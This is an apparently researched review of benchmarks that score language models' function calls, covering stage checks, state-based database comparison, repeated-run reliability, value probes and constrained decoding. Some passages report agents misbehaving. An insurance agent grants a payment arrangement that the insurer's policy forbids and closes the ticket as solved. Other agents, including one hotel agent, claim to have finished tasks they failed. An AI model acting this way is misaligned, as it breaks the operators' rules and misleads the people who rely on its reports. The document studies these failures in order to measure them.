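The detailed results suggest that something other than competition between functions is the main problem. On Glaive, the pass rate for single attempts fell from 0.615 with 50 functions to 0.238 with 100, then hardly changed, and was 0.268 with 3,000. If competition were the main problem, 3,000 functions should be much harder than 100.

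The prompts for the long lists were also suspiciously uniform in length. Every prompt on BFCL and Tool-Call-Data was 8,192 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes), and those on Glaive averaged 8,184. Because 8,192 is a common limit on input length, the software may well have cut off the longer lists. If so, some models never received the description of the function they were supposed to call. The experiment would still show that long lists cause failures in this setup, but not that the models were bad at choosing from them.

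TAAG's breakdown was meant to show which repair each dataset needed. For single attempts on BFCL, the value check had the lowest pass rate, at 0.501, and Garimella and colleagues would respond by improving how models ground their values. On Tool-Call-Data, the field check had the lowest pass rate, at 0.481, which suggests enforcing the schema.

The published stage rates are hard to interpret, though. On BFCL they were 0.659, 0.558 and 0.501. Conditional rates for one set of calls should multiply to the overall pass rate, but these multiply to 0.18, while the reported pass rate was 0.429. Averaging could explain the difference. If a model passed every check with short lists and none with long ones, and the software recorded a zero for stages that no call reached, each stage rate and the overall pass rate would average 50%, although three rates of 50% multiply to 12.5%. The averages are also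 a weak basis for choosing a repair, because they combine short lists with long ones, where the problem may have been the length of the prompt.

### Passing every stage with the wrong call

Garimella and colleagues also scored the models' final calls against reference calls using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's output that was correct) with recall (the share of the correct answer that the model produced). If TAAG measures what matters, a higher pass rate should come with a higher F1.

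In the retry experiments, a model could make up to 15 attempts at each request and received only the word "No" after a failed attempt. The average pass rate rose from 0.438 to 0.586, but F1 rose only from 0.511 to 0.540. Another table in the paper gives the pass rate after retries as 0.629, which would widen the gap between the two gains. For the two general instruction-following models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, the pass rate rose from 0.435 to 0.522 while F1 fell from 0.562 to 0.489. The retries also used roughly ten times as many tokens.

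The pattern was similar when the feedback named the exact requirement that a call had violated, not just the stage. Pass rates rose on all three sources, by between 0.019 and 0.117. F1 fell by 0.013 to 0.017, too little to distinguish from no change.

In Garimella and colleagues' view, TAAG is meant to expose this gap, because a model can fix a function's name or ground its values without getting much closer to the reference. But the gap is also evidence against TAAG. The retries ended as soon as any call passed TAAG's three stages, so a model could succeed without finding the right call.

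The lamp refund shows how this can happen. The customer wrote, "Refund $54 of order 8812, the lamp came scratched." The table applies TAAG's published rules to the correct call and the seven wrong responses, and adds what a scorer would find if it compared the template and the values with the reference call separately:

| Response | TAAG | Template against reference | Values against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
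| Correct call | Fails on values | Right | Right |
| Unparseable output | Fails on name | None | Not scored |
| No call | Fails on name | None | Not scored |
| Wrong function | **Passes** | Wrong | Not scored |
| Misnamed parameter | Fails on fields | Wrong | Not scored |
| Omitted amount | Fails on values | Wrong | Not scored |
| Dollars in place of cents | Fails on values | Right | Wrong |
| Swapped digits | Fails on values | Right | Wrong |

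Only the response `cancel_order(order_id="8812")` passes TAAG. The function is on the list, the call includes its one required field, and "8812" is in the message. The correct refund fails because the message contains neither "5400" nor "damaged".

The refund without an amount passes the field check because the schema doesn't require `amount_cents`. It then fails the value check, but only because of the word "damaged", which is correct. A developer who relied on this result would try to fix the wrong part of the call.

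A model that followed TAAG's more specific feedback could turn the correct refund into a wrong one. When a number isn't in the request, the feedback includes "Use the exact numbers from the user's request." The model would then change 5400 to 54. If it also replaced "damaged" with "scratched", the shop's own validator would reject the call, but the call would pass every stage of TAAG because TAAG checks field names against the schema but doesn't check allowed values.

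This example is unusually difficult for TAAG because two of the three values need converting. The grounding test works much better when a request contains the exact values that the call needs, and even in this example it would catch the swapped digits in the order number.

An acceptable call can also get a low F1 because it differs from the reference. In the password example, the list of ten functions also contains `generate_password`, which takes no parameters. A model that called it would presumably pass TAAG and would give the user a random password, but the reference names `generate_random_password`. Garimella and colleagues don't report a manual check of the calls that passed TAAG and failed against the reference, so it isn't known how many were acceptable.

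The gap in the first stage is more serious because models often choose the wrong function from the list. In 2024, Liu and colleagues put this mistake in its own category and found it was the main source of errors across the models and datasets they studied. TAAG can catch such a call only if its fields or values happen to fail a later check.

These weaknesses come from scoring without a reference call and from matching values word by word, not from scoring the structure and the values separately. In the table, comparing the template and the values with the reference puts every error in the right class and accepts the correct call. A benchmark that already has reference calls, such as BFCL, could report both scores without collecting new data.

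Separate scores can still be wrong if the reference is incomplete. If it lists only one of the two correct ways to refund the full $80, a model that chooses the other is marked as making a structural error.

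## Checking what the call did to the service

If a customer wants all $80 back for order 8812, the model can either omit `amount_cents` or set it to 8000, and both calls leave the same records in the shop's database. State-based scoring checks those records, so nobody has to list every acceptable call in advance.

The records also matter to the customer and the shop. Microsoft (2026) notes that agents, models that carry out a task over a series of calls, change records of bookings and refunds, so their mistakes create costs and cleanup work. A convincing reply can hide such a mistake. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent finds the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. Someone who read only the conversation might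 pass the run, and the guest would discover the failure at check-in.

The hotel agent could also reach the right result by several routes. It could open the support ticket before the booking, skip the guest's profile or repeat a look-up after a temporary fault, and the guest's request would still be on file. Similarly, if the shop's validator rejects a call because the model misnamed `amount`, and the model fixes the name on its next attempt, the customer receives the right refund. A scorer that judged only the first call would count this as a failure.

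### From known records to a verdict

ThinkingBox, Microsoft's system for running such tests, takes each task through six steps:

1. It loads the task, including the starting records, the available functions and the checks.
2. It starts a fresh copy of the service and fills it with the starting records.
3. The agent talks to the customer, played by a second language model, and makes calls. The copy carries them out and returns results or errors.
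4. When the conversation ends, the software collects the final records.
5. The checks compare these records with the expected ones.
6. The software shuts the copy down.

Without the fresh copy, a refund from an earlier run would still be in the database. The agent also mustn't see the answer, so the checks and the starting data are hidden from it, according to Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, a guide to running the benchmark on another platform. BFCL's multi-turn tasks use a similar method but check the state after every turn, as EvalScope's *bfcl v3* explains.

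There are three common ways to do the comparison in step 5. The strictest uses a hash, a short code computed from data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different code. The scorer passes the run if the final database and the expected database have the same hash. This catches every unwanted change, but a mismatch doesn't show what went wrong.

A state difference is more informative. The scorer compares the records before and after the run to list those the agent added, deleted or updated, then checks this list against the expected changes.

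Benchmark authors can also write checks for a particular task, such as "order 8812 has exactly one refund, of 5,400 cents". These checks can accept several final states, but they catch only the faults their authors thought to test for.

Suppose the shop's test copy starts with two orders and no refunds. Order 8812 cost $80, and order 8821 belongs to another customer and cost $120. Three of the wrong calls for the $54 lamp refund would leave these records:

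| Call | Refund on order 8812 | Refund on order 8821 | Fault in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call | $54.00 | None | None |
| Omitted amount | $80.00 | None | Wrong amount |
| Dollars in place of cents | $0.54 | None | Wrong amount |
| Swapped digits | None | $54.00 | One refund missing, one extra |

The shop's validator accepted all three wrong calls, but comparing the records catches them. Checking only order 8812 would catch them too. However, that check would pass a model that made the correct refund and also sent $54 to the owner of order 8821. A scorer therefore needs to look for extra effects as well as missing ones.

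### τ-bench and τ²-Bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applied state-based scoring to customer service. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent receives a written policy and talks to a simulated customer, whose instructions allow only one correct outcome.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The run passes if the agent changes the database only by returning the bottle and refunding the right card, and if its replies contain "54.04" and "41.64". GPT-4o, the best model at the time, succeeded on 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks.

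Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass without behaving correctly. For example, it might process the return before the customer confirms it, which would break the shop's policy but leave the right records.

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom service where the customer can also act, for instance by turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The benchmark has five kinds of check, and each task can use some or all of them:

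- whether the final database matches the expected one;
- whether particular conditions hold, such as the phone having a connection;
- whether the replies contain the required information;
- whether the conversation fits a description such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue";
- whether the required actions took place.

In retail and airline tasks, an agent has to pass both the database check and the check on what it told the customer, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). Telecom tasks use only the checks on particular conditions. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks.

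### Copies of real APIs

Yao and colleagues invented simplified services. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) instead copied parts of four real APIs: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. They built the copies from public documentation and tested them against the real services. *Agent-Diff*'s 224 tasks need at least 5.3 calls on average.

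One task concerns two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. The agent has to delete the copy in the wrong folder, read the other and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The correct result is one deletion and one update. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, unless it is in a field that reviewers have set the scorer to ignore, such as the time of the last update. An agent that meets eight of a task's ten conditions but deletes an unrelated file therefore scores zero.

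Yao and colleagues require the whole final database in τ-bench to be identical to the expected one. This should catch changes to unrelated records, although Pysklo and colleagues say τ-bench doesn't check for them. *Agent-Diff* differs more clearly from τ-bench in testing each expected change separately, so it can give partial credit.

Partial credit can change the ranking. Without API documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash with partial credit (74.9 versus 73.8 out of 100), but it completed only 52% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 67%. The best of the nine models, DeepSeek-v3.2, completed 76%.

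*Agent-Diff* also reports that models given the relevant documentation recovered from execution errors 54.8% of the time. A scorer that required every call to be right would have marked those runs as failures.

### ThinkingBox-Bench

Microsoft's ThinkingBox-Bench has 507 tasks set in five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Microsoft first tested 12 models, running each task 20 times. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) extended this to 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, with the same 20 runs per task, or 10,140 runs per model.

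Every task compares the final database with the expected one by hash. The expected changes for the quiet-room request are:

| Record | Before the run | After a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | No special requests | One special request, for a quiet room that is not near the lifts or ice machines |
| Support ticket | Open | Solved, with a note that the agent changed the booking |

In thirty tasks, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final reply. For the quiet room, it checks whether the agent says that the preference is subject to availability.

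Li and colleagues show a successful run by GPT-5.4 on a quiet-room task. Of its eight calls, six were look-ups and only two changed anything, by adding the request to the booking and closing the ticket. The agent found an existing ticket about the request and reused it instead of creating a new one, which would have been an extra effect. Scoring the run against reference calls would have required deciding which look-ups were necessary, but look-ups don't affect the result of the state check.

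To find out how often a failed run looks successful, Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models. They applied three increasingly strict tests that don't look at the database:

| What the failed run looked like | Runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent declared the task finished and asked no further question | 67,763 | 84.86% |
| It had also made at least one call that can change records | 64,586 | 80.88% |
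| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.24% |

About two-thirds of the failures would therefore have passed all three tests. This is good evidence against judging an agent by whether it seems to have finished. It is weaker evidence against comparing the agent's calls with reference calls. None of the three tests checked whether the agent had used the right functions or values, so such a comparison might have caught many of the same failures.

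In one such failure, an insurance customer asked for more time to pay an overdue $210. The agent looked up her history and found two payment arrangements in the past 12 months, the most the insurer's policy allowed her. It granted a third anyway and marked the ticket as solved. None of its calls returned an error, but it should have refused the request.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

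A single run can't show whether an agent would succeed again. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish two measures. The chance of at least one success in *k* runs is called pass@k, and the chance of success in all *k* runs is pass^k. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the figures for eight runs are:

```
pass@8 = 1 − (1 − 0.9)^8 = 0.99999999
pass^8 = 0.9^8           ≈ 0.43
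```

If eight customers make equivalent refund requests, the agent is almost certain to get at least one right, but it has only a 43% chance of getting all eight right. The chance of at least one success is useful if somebody can check several attempts and keep the best one, but a shop that sends real refunds usually has only one attempt per customer.

These formulas apply to a single task. Across 100 tasks, an ordinary benchmark would give the same 90% score to an agent with a 90% chance of success on each task and to one that always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on the other ten. The first agent's pass^8 is 43%, while the second's is 90%.

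ThinkingBox-Bench shows that models with similar averages can differ in this way:

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 401 of 507 | 241 of 507 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 462 of 507 | 128 of 507 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 360 of 507 | 231 of 507 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 476 of 507 | 68 of 507 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus passed nearly twice as many tasks in all 20 runs. It also failed 106 tasks every time, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. A developer might find Opus easier to work with because they can better predict which tasks need a human. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once but was much less consistent.

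The published percentages for pass^20 are calculated in different ways. Microsoft's first report gives 25.25% for GPT-5.4, which is 128 of 507 tasks. Li and colleagues give 30.62% for the same count because their formula raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore adds 0.95^20, or about 0.36 of a task, even though the agent failed it once. The counts in the table don't include these fractions.

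Repeating a task measures only one kind of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real users also phrase the same request in different ways and that real APIs sometimes fail. An agent that refunds the lamp correctly 20 times in a test environment without failures might still refund it twice if the shop's server fails to confirm the first refund.

### Finding the cause of a wrong record

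A wrong final state doesn't show whether the template or a value was at fault. In the lamp example, the shop refunds $80 whether the model omits `amount_cents`, which is a structural error, or writes `amount_cents=8000`, which is a value error. The records are the same in both cases, so comparing states can't tell the two errors apart. Similarly, unparseable output, a missing call and a call that the validator rejects all leave order 8812 without a refund.

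Even a detailed list of differences can mislead readers about what went wrong in the calls. Li and colleagues found a wrong field value in 77.61% of the failed runs, but a wrong value in a record can also come from a missing call. In one retail task, a customer asked about a missing package, and the agent found the ticket and reported its status. The retailer's policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold, but it never made that call, so the ticket's status was wrong.

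Defenders can reply that a test environment also records every call, so researchers can look for the cause afterwards. They have done this in several ways, all of which take extra work:

- Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by hand. Four failed because of faults in the customer's instructions. In 55% of the other 36, the agent had used a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or incomplete information.
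- Pysklo and colleagues had a language model label the errors in 4,032 runs, with separate categories for choosing the wrong operation and for getting its parameters wrong.
- Li and colleagues used fixed rules. These put an average of 79.9% of each model's failures into a class called "tool usage", which covers any tool error, failed precondition or unsuccessful look-up that the agent didn't recover from.

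The last class is too broad to separate structural errors from value errors. A failed look-up could come from a wrong function or from a mistyped order number. To tell the two apart, researchers would still need to compare the calls themselves with the schema and the request.

### Calls that leave no record

Another objection is that many calls only read information. If a customer asks how much the shop refunded on order 8812, a state check alone would pass the model whether it looks up that order, looks up somebody else's or invents an answer, because none of these changes the database.

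Checks on the reply fill part of this gap. τ-bench looks for required text, such as the two amounts in the water bottle task, but an agent could pass by attaching the right amounts to the wrong options. ThinkingBox uses a language model to check requirements that an agent can meet in different words. But 477 of its 507 tasks have no check on the reply, so an agent that makes the correct change passes even if it describes the change wrongly. Li and colleagues accepted this because judging every reply with a language model would make the verdicts less consistent.

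A correct reply doesn't prove that the agent behaved well, either. The final records and the reply could both be correct even if the agent opened another customer's order before finding the right one. Catching that error requires checking the calls. τ²-Bench can require particular actions, and Microsoft suggests checking calls when a task requires or forbids a specific action.

### The cost of a test service

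A state check needs a working simulation of the shop, with orders, customers, rules and functions that change the records correctly, whereas a reference call for the lamp takes one line. ThinkingBox's retailer alone has 11 simulated systems, 22 database tables and 33 functions. *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, a larger test environment for business software, has 164 tables and 512 functions.

Writing the tasks also takes work. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and used the results to look for faulty or ambiguous instructions. If a task had two reasonable outcomes, comparing the result with one expected database would fail some good answers. Li and colleagues therefore excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes, which makes scoring easier but leaves out a kind of request that real staff have to handle. Even carefully written tasks can be scored wrongly, because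 simulated customers sometimes make a task impossible to complete.

Automation can reduce the work of creating these tests. Barres and colleagues used language models to draft the telecom service's code and data, corrected the results by hand and combined 15 groups of small problems into 2,285 tasks. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a language model helps create tasks for ten kinds of service, and the software keeps a task only if running its reference action produces exactly the expected records. But Barres and colleagues say adding a new kind of service still relies heavily on human experts.

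Running the tests is also expensive, especially with repeated trials. Li and colleagues estimate that running every ThinkingBox task 20 times costs about $870 for GPT-5.4 and $3,206 for Claude Opus 5, not counting the simulated customer or the servers.

A developer can reuse a test copy of a service for new models and new tasks, which spreads out the work of building it. But the developer also has to update the copy as the real service changes. Pysklo and colleagues aimed to match the real APIs only on the requests that their tasks use. A model that tried another valid way to complete a task could fail because the copy didn't support the requests it needed.

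## Whether structure or values cause most failures

Recent papers give developers conflicting advice about which errors to fix first. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, argue that current models produce well-formed calls and that most of their errors are in the parameter values. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs in Web API Integration Tasks*, found that models often chose the wrong operation, left out required parameters or invented new ones.

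Most of the disagreement between the two groups comes from how they set up the task, such as what information they gave the models. Yu and colleagues told the model which function to call and showed it the schema. Maninger and colleagues provided no documentation, so their models had to rely on what they had learned in training about how each service works.

### Models that could hardly make a call

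*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 73 working APIs and 314 dialogues containing 753 correct calls. A model's call counted as correct if it made the same database queries or changes as the recorded call and returned the same result. In the easiest condition, the model saw the documentation for the APIs it needed. In the others, it had to search for an API first, or plan a chain of calls and search for each API.

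Alpaca-7B and ChatGLM-6.2B got about 20% of calls right in the easiest condition and had almost no success at searching or planning. GPT-3 Davinci, a much larger model, could hardly use the functions, presumably because it struggled to make calls in general, not just to pick particular values. Training Alpaca on 1,888 dialogues that language models had generated raised its scores by roughly 25 percentage points, which brought it close to GPT-3.5 but well behind GPT-4.

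A small model can still have this problem if nobody has trained it for the task. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,240 of BFCL's non-live Python cases, before and after fine-tuning it on 1,793 examples of their own. The paper gives scores by category, and combining them with the category sizes shows where the failures were:

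| BFCL cases | Number | Failures before training | Failures after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call is needed | 1,000 | 528 | 166 |
| No function fits | 240 | 237 | 17 |
| Total | 1,240 | 765 | 183 |

Before training, the model almost always made a call when it should have made none, and these needless calls accounted for 31% of its failures. After a little training, they accounted for 9%, so the mix of errors can change a great deal within the same model. The category scores don't separate template errors from value errors in the other failures.

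### ParamBench and the case for values

Yu and colleagues published ParamBench in August 2026. It contains 1,022 calls to 81 cloud-network functions (APIs). Some calls come from the verified records of an industrial agent that diagnoses network faults. The researchers generated the harder calls from the functions' schemas. For each call, the model gets an instruction, the schema of the right function and the results of earlier calls, and only has to fill in the parameters.

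The paper describes three things that make this difficult:

- **Nesting.** A parameter can be a list of objects that contain further lists, and the model has to put each value at the right depth.
- **Fields that depend on other fields.** A network route needs a `NextHopId` if its `NextHopType` is "RouterInterface". Schemas rarely state such rules in a form that a validator can check, so the model has to find them in the prose descriptions.
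- **Values from earlier results.** One call returns the identifier that the next one needs, often among dozens of other fields.

A fixed rule turns these features into five difficulty levels:

| Level | Features of the call | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No nesting, no dependent fields, no values from earlier results | 102 |
| 2 | At most one layer of nesting and one easily found value from an earlier result, no dependent fields | 198 |
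| 3 | At most two layers of nesting, no dependent fields | 208 |
| 4 | At most three layers of nesting, at least one dependent field | 256 |
| 5 | Everything else | 258 |

In the paper's example of a level 5 call, a user reports slow queries on a database and asks for its performance between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to take the database's identifier from an earlier result, work out which three performance measures the user wants, and convert the times to UTC. Converting the times is the same sort of task as turning $54 into 5,400 cents.

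The example's level 5 label also conflicts with the published rule, which assigns level 5 only to calls with at least three layers of nesting. This call has four plain text parameters and no nesting, so it should be level 4 at most. Either the rule or the label must be wrong, so the overall scores are safer to rely on than the differences between levels.

Those overall scores are low. Yu and colleagues tested four large models on 293 calls to 24 of the functions. The F1 scores are shown here out of 100 and include credit for each correct field.

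| Model | Exact match, no examples | Exact match, three examples | F1, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4% | 34.5% | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4% | 41.3% | 80.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5% | 38.9% | 78.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 39.2% | 65.7 |

The models got most fields right, but most calls still contained at least one mistake. Giving the models examples helped only a little, so unfamiliarity with the format was probably not the main cause.

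In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of failed calls violated the schema. Yu and colleagues describe the rest as "schema-valid but value-wrong" and conclude that, in practice, only the values are hard to get right.

### What the 2.1% leaves out

The audit is good evidence that a validator would catch very few of these failures, but much weaker evidence that structure is nearly solved. A schema-valid call can still have the wrong template, like the refund without an amount. A network route without its `NextHopId` would also pass the validator if the schema states that requirement only in prose. Yu and colleagues list such rules among their three main difficulties, so some of the failures they call "value-wrong" are probably missing-parameter errors.

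Their own experiments also suggest that superfluous parameters are common. One of their methods can delete parameters from a finished call but can't change any values. When they applied it to a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, exact match on ParamBench rose from 35.8% to 44.4%, or about 25 more correct calls out of 293. The model had originally failed 188, so at least 13% of its failures came entirely from parameters that should not have been there. The share may be different for the frontier models in the audit, but it is unlikely to be zero.

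ParamBench also can't measure how often a model picks the wrong function, because the model doesn't choose the function. Yu and colleagues justify this by saying that retrieval or routing can often handle the choice. That may be reasonable for an agent with a fixed procedure for diagnosing faults, but a model that handles customer requests for a shop still has to choose between `refund` and `cancel_order`.

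The paper doesn't name the seven models in its audit or give the number of calls checked. The audit's result may also depend on the prompt. In a separate test on BFCL requests, GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% without examples because it failed to write calls that the software could parse. With three examples, it scored 61.6%. An audit of the outputs written without examples would have found that format errors were the main problem, even in a frontier model.

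### Predicting a wrong value before the model writes it

If values cause many failures and a validator can't detect them, developers need another way to find them. Yu and colleagues looked inside the model. At each position in a text, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote each parameter's value, and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from it whether the value would be correct:

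```
r = σ(w · h + b)
```

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. To train the probe, the researchers had the model answer requests with known answers and labelled each value right or wrong. The probe predicted best from layers about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The probe had an AUC of 0.986. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The probability that the model assigned to its own words, a common measure of confidence, had an AUC of 0.914.

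The researchers then used the probe to choose training data. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of requests with known answers, let it answer many more requests without them, and kept an answer only if the probe gave it a high enough score. Finally, they trained the original model on the enlarged set. They did this with five open models on ParamBench and six other benchmarks:

| Training | Average exact match |
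|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| Known answers only | 51.6% |
| Plus all of the model's own answers | 53.9% |
| Plus answers chosen by token probability | 44.2% |
| Plus answers chosen by majority vote | 48.9% |
| Plus answers chosen by the probe | 59.6% |

Choosing the same number of answers by token probability made the models worse than training on the known answers alone, so the probe clearly picks up something useful. But the largest gain, 32 points, came from training on the small set of known answers. Yu and colleagues say this step fixed most of the format errors, since the untrained models often couldn't write well-formed parameters. Even this paper's results suggest that fixing structure should come first for small untrained models.

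The probe works well only on the kind of data it was trained on. Its AUC dropped to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B on NESTFUL, a benchmark of chained calls, so a developer would need to train a new probe for each set of functions. The probe also scores only the parameters that the model writes. If the model omits `amount_cents`, `refund(order_id="8812", reason="damaged")` could still get a high score because both of its values are right.

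### WAPIIBench and the case for structure

Maninger and colleagues designed WAPIIBench for a programmer's version of the task. The model writes JavaScript code that sends a request to a web service. Instead of a short function name, the code needs an endpoint, which is a web address combined with an HTTP method such as GET or POST. For the lamp refund, it might look like this:

```javascript
axios.post('https://shop.example/refunds', {
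  order_id: '8812', amount_cents: 5400, reason: 'damaged'
});
```

The endpoint corresponds to the function name, so a wrong endpoint is a structural error. The benchmark has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four real APIs: 174 for the messaging service Slack, 167 for the project management tool Asana, 37 for Google Calendar and 17 for Google Sheets. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks from the official specifications, and the researchers checked all of them by hand and corrected 58. The scoring software runs the generated code, intercepts the request before it leaves the computer, and compares it with the reference.

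The models complete code in two set-ups, without seeing a specification in either. In full completion, the code stops after `axios.` and the model writes everything else, including the endpoint. In argument completion, the endpoint is already there and the model adds only the parameters.

The benchmark is unusually useful for this question because it scores endpoints, parameter names and values separately. Like TAAG's, its score for values counts only parameters with the right name.

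In the first tests, the best open model, Code Llama 70B, got 30% of the tasks right when it had to find the endpoint and 40% when it didn't. Among models whose code ran, 14% to 39% of the web addresses they wrote did not exist in the API. Maninger and colleagues concluded that finding the right parameter was harder for the models than giving it the right value.

In July 2026, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues repeated their earlier tests with slightly different prompts and software. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, they report that GPT-4o chose the right endpoint in 73% of tasks and got the whole call right in 58%. A call to the wrong endpoint always fails, so wrong endpoints account for about 64% of its failures. When GPT-4o got a parameter's name right, it also got the value right 97% of the time.

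The scores for structure were less stable than those for values. When given the endpoint, GPT-4o got 77% of tasks right in 2025 but only 59% in 2026. The share of its calls that broke the specification rose from 9% to 31%, while its accuracy on values hardly changed, from 95% to 96%. The researchers attribute differences between the two papers to small changes in the prompt and improvements to the scoring. If such changes can more than triple the number of specification errors, a single test is weak evidence of how often a model makes them in general.

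### Adding documentation and constraints

The July 2026 paper also tested two ways to reduce these errors on 24 open models. The first, retrieval-augmented generation, searches the API's specification for the five endpoints that best fit the task and adds their descriptions to the prompt. The right endpoint was among the five 95.2% of the time.

The second method is constrained decoding. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding sets that probability to zero for any token that would break a rule. In the refund call, the model could continue `amount` only as `amount_cents`, and it couldn't close the call until it had included `order_id` and `reason`.

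Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that turns an API's specification into such rules. The model first chooses an HTTP method that the API uses, then an address that exists for that method, then parameters that the endpoint allows, and finally values of the right type. The rules don't cover everything in a specification, such as the permitted range of a number or conditions that appear only in a description.

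The average shares of fully correct calls were:

| Task | No help | Retrieval | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds the endpoint | 13% | 22% | 28% |
| Endpoint supplied | 26% | About the same | 57% |

The 13% excludes seven models that produced no runnable code without constraints. With constraints, all seven wrote working code, so the true improvement is larger than the first row shows.

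Retrieving documentation mainly helped models find endpoints. The share of tasks in which GPT-4o chose the right endpoint rose from 73% to 94%, and the share of its failures that involved a wrong endpoint fell from about 64% to 18%, but its overall score rose only from 58% to 66%. DeepSeek-Coder 33B improved from 60% to 90% on endpoints but only from 17% to 24% overall.

Retrieval limited the scores because it led the models to add parameters that the tasks didn't call for, though a schema would accept them all. Every endpoint in Asana's API accepts an optional `opt_pretty` parameter, which makes replies easier for people to read. It appeared in every description the models received, and many models used it. With the endpoint supplied, unnecessary parameters rose from about 5% to 10% of all the parameters the open models wrote.

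Constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and parameters, as designed. When models had to find the endpoint themselves, every endpoint they used was real, but on average only 49% of the calls that ran used the right one. A constrained model can't invent an endpoint such as `refund_order`, but it can still choose a real one, such as `cancel_order`, that doesn't match the request.

When the researchers supplied the endpoint, constraints changed the mix of errors considerably. The averages below cover calls that ran, from the 23 open models that the researchers could test with constraints:

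| Measure | No help | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Needed parameters that the model included | 63% | 97% |
| Correct values, if the name was right | 90% | 93% |
| Written parameters that the endpoint forbids | 18% | 0% |
| Written parameters that were allowed but unnecessary | 5% | 8% |

Without constraints, missing and invented parameters were far more common than wrong values. With constraints, few parameters were missing and none were invented, so wrong values and unnecessary parameters became the most common errors, at similar rates. This supports Yu and colleagues' view that values matter more once software enforces the schema, but it also shows that enforcing the schema doesn't remove all structural errors.

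With the endpoint supplied, constraints reduced the share of runnable code from 98% to 85%, perhaps because blocking a model's most likely tokens leads it to generate text it would not normally produce. They also slowed generation from about 30 tokens a second to between 7 and 10, although the implementation was an unoptimised prototype and other systems add almost no delay.

Combining retrieval and constraints gave the best individual results. DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 67% of tasks right when it had to find the endpoint, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B got 73% right when the endpoint was supplied. But on average, models given the endpoint did worse with the combination than with constraints alone, because retrieval again led them to add unnecessary parameters.

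### Why the tests disagree

The two benchmarks make different parts of the call difficult:

| Test | Choice of function | Documentation | Values | Most common faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPIIBench, full completion | Model, from memory | None | In the task | Wrong endpoints |
| WAPIIBench, endpoint supplied | Already made | None | In the task | Missing and invented parameters |
| WAPIIBench, endpoint supplied, constraints | Already made | Enforced during writing | In the task | Unnecessary parameters, wrong values |
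| ParamBench | Already made | Schema in the prompt | Often worked out from earlier results | Schema-valid errors of both kinds |

WAPIIBench makes values easy to fill in by including every parameter from the reference answer in the task description. In one task, the user asks to save a project as a template and gives the project's identifier and the template's name, so the model only has to copy both. ParamBench makes choosing a function easy by supplying the right one, but many of its values have to be found in earlier results or converted. Neither benchmark can show which kind of error is more common in general.

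Maninger and colleagues' test of GPT-4o with and without documentation comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the model and the tasks stayed the same. Showing the model the relevant endpoints removed most of the wrong choices. A developer whose model already sees a short list of functions should therefore expect fewer structural errors than WAPIIBench's headline results suggest. Garimella and colleagues' experiments suggested that wrong choices may become common again with a long list, although their prompts may have cut off some of the functions.

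Familiarity also matters. The July 2026 paper added 28 tasks from real code on GitHub, covering 11 APIs. Models whose code ran got 47% of these right without any help, compared with 13% of the original tasks. The researchers think this is because real programs mostly use common operations, which the models would have seen often in training. A company's private API would be unfamiliar to a model, so results from memory are a poor guide to how it would perform with that API's documentation.

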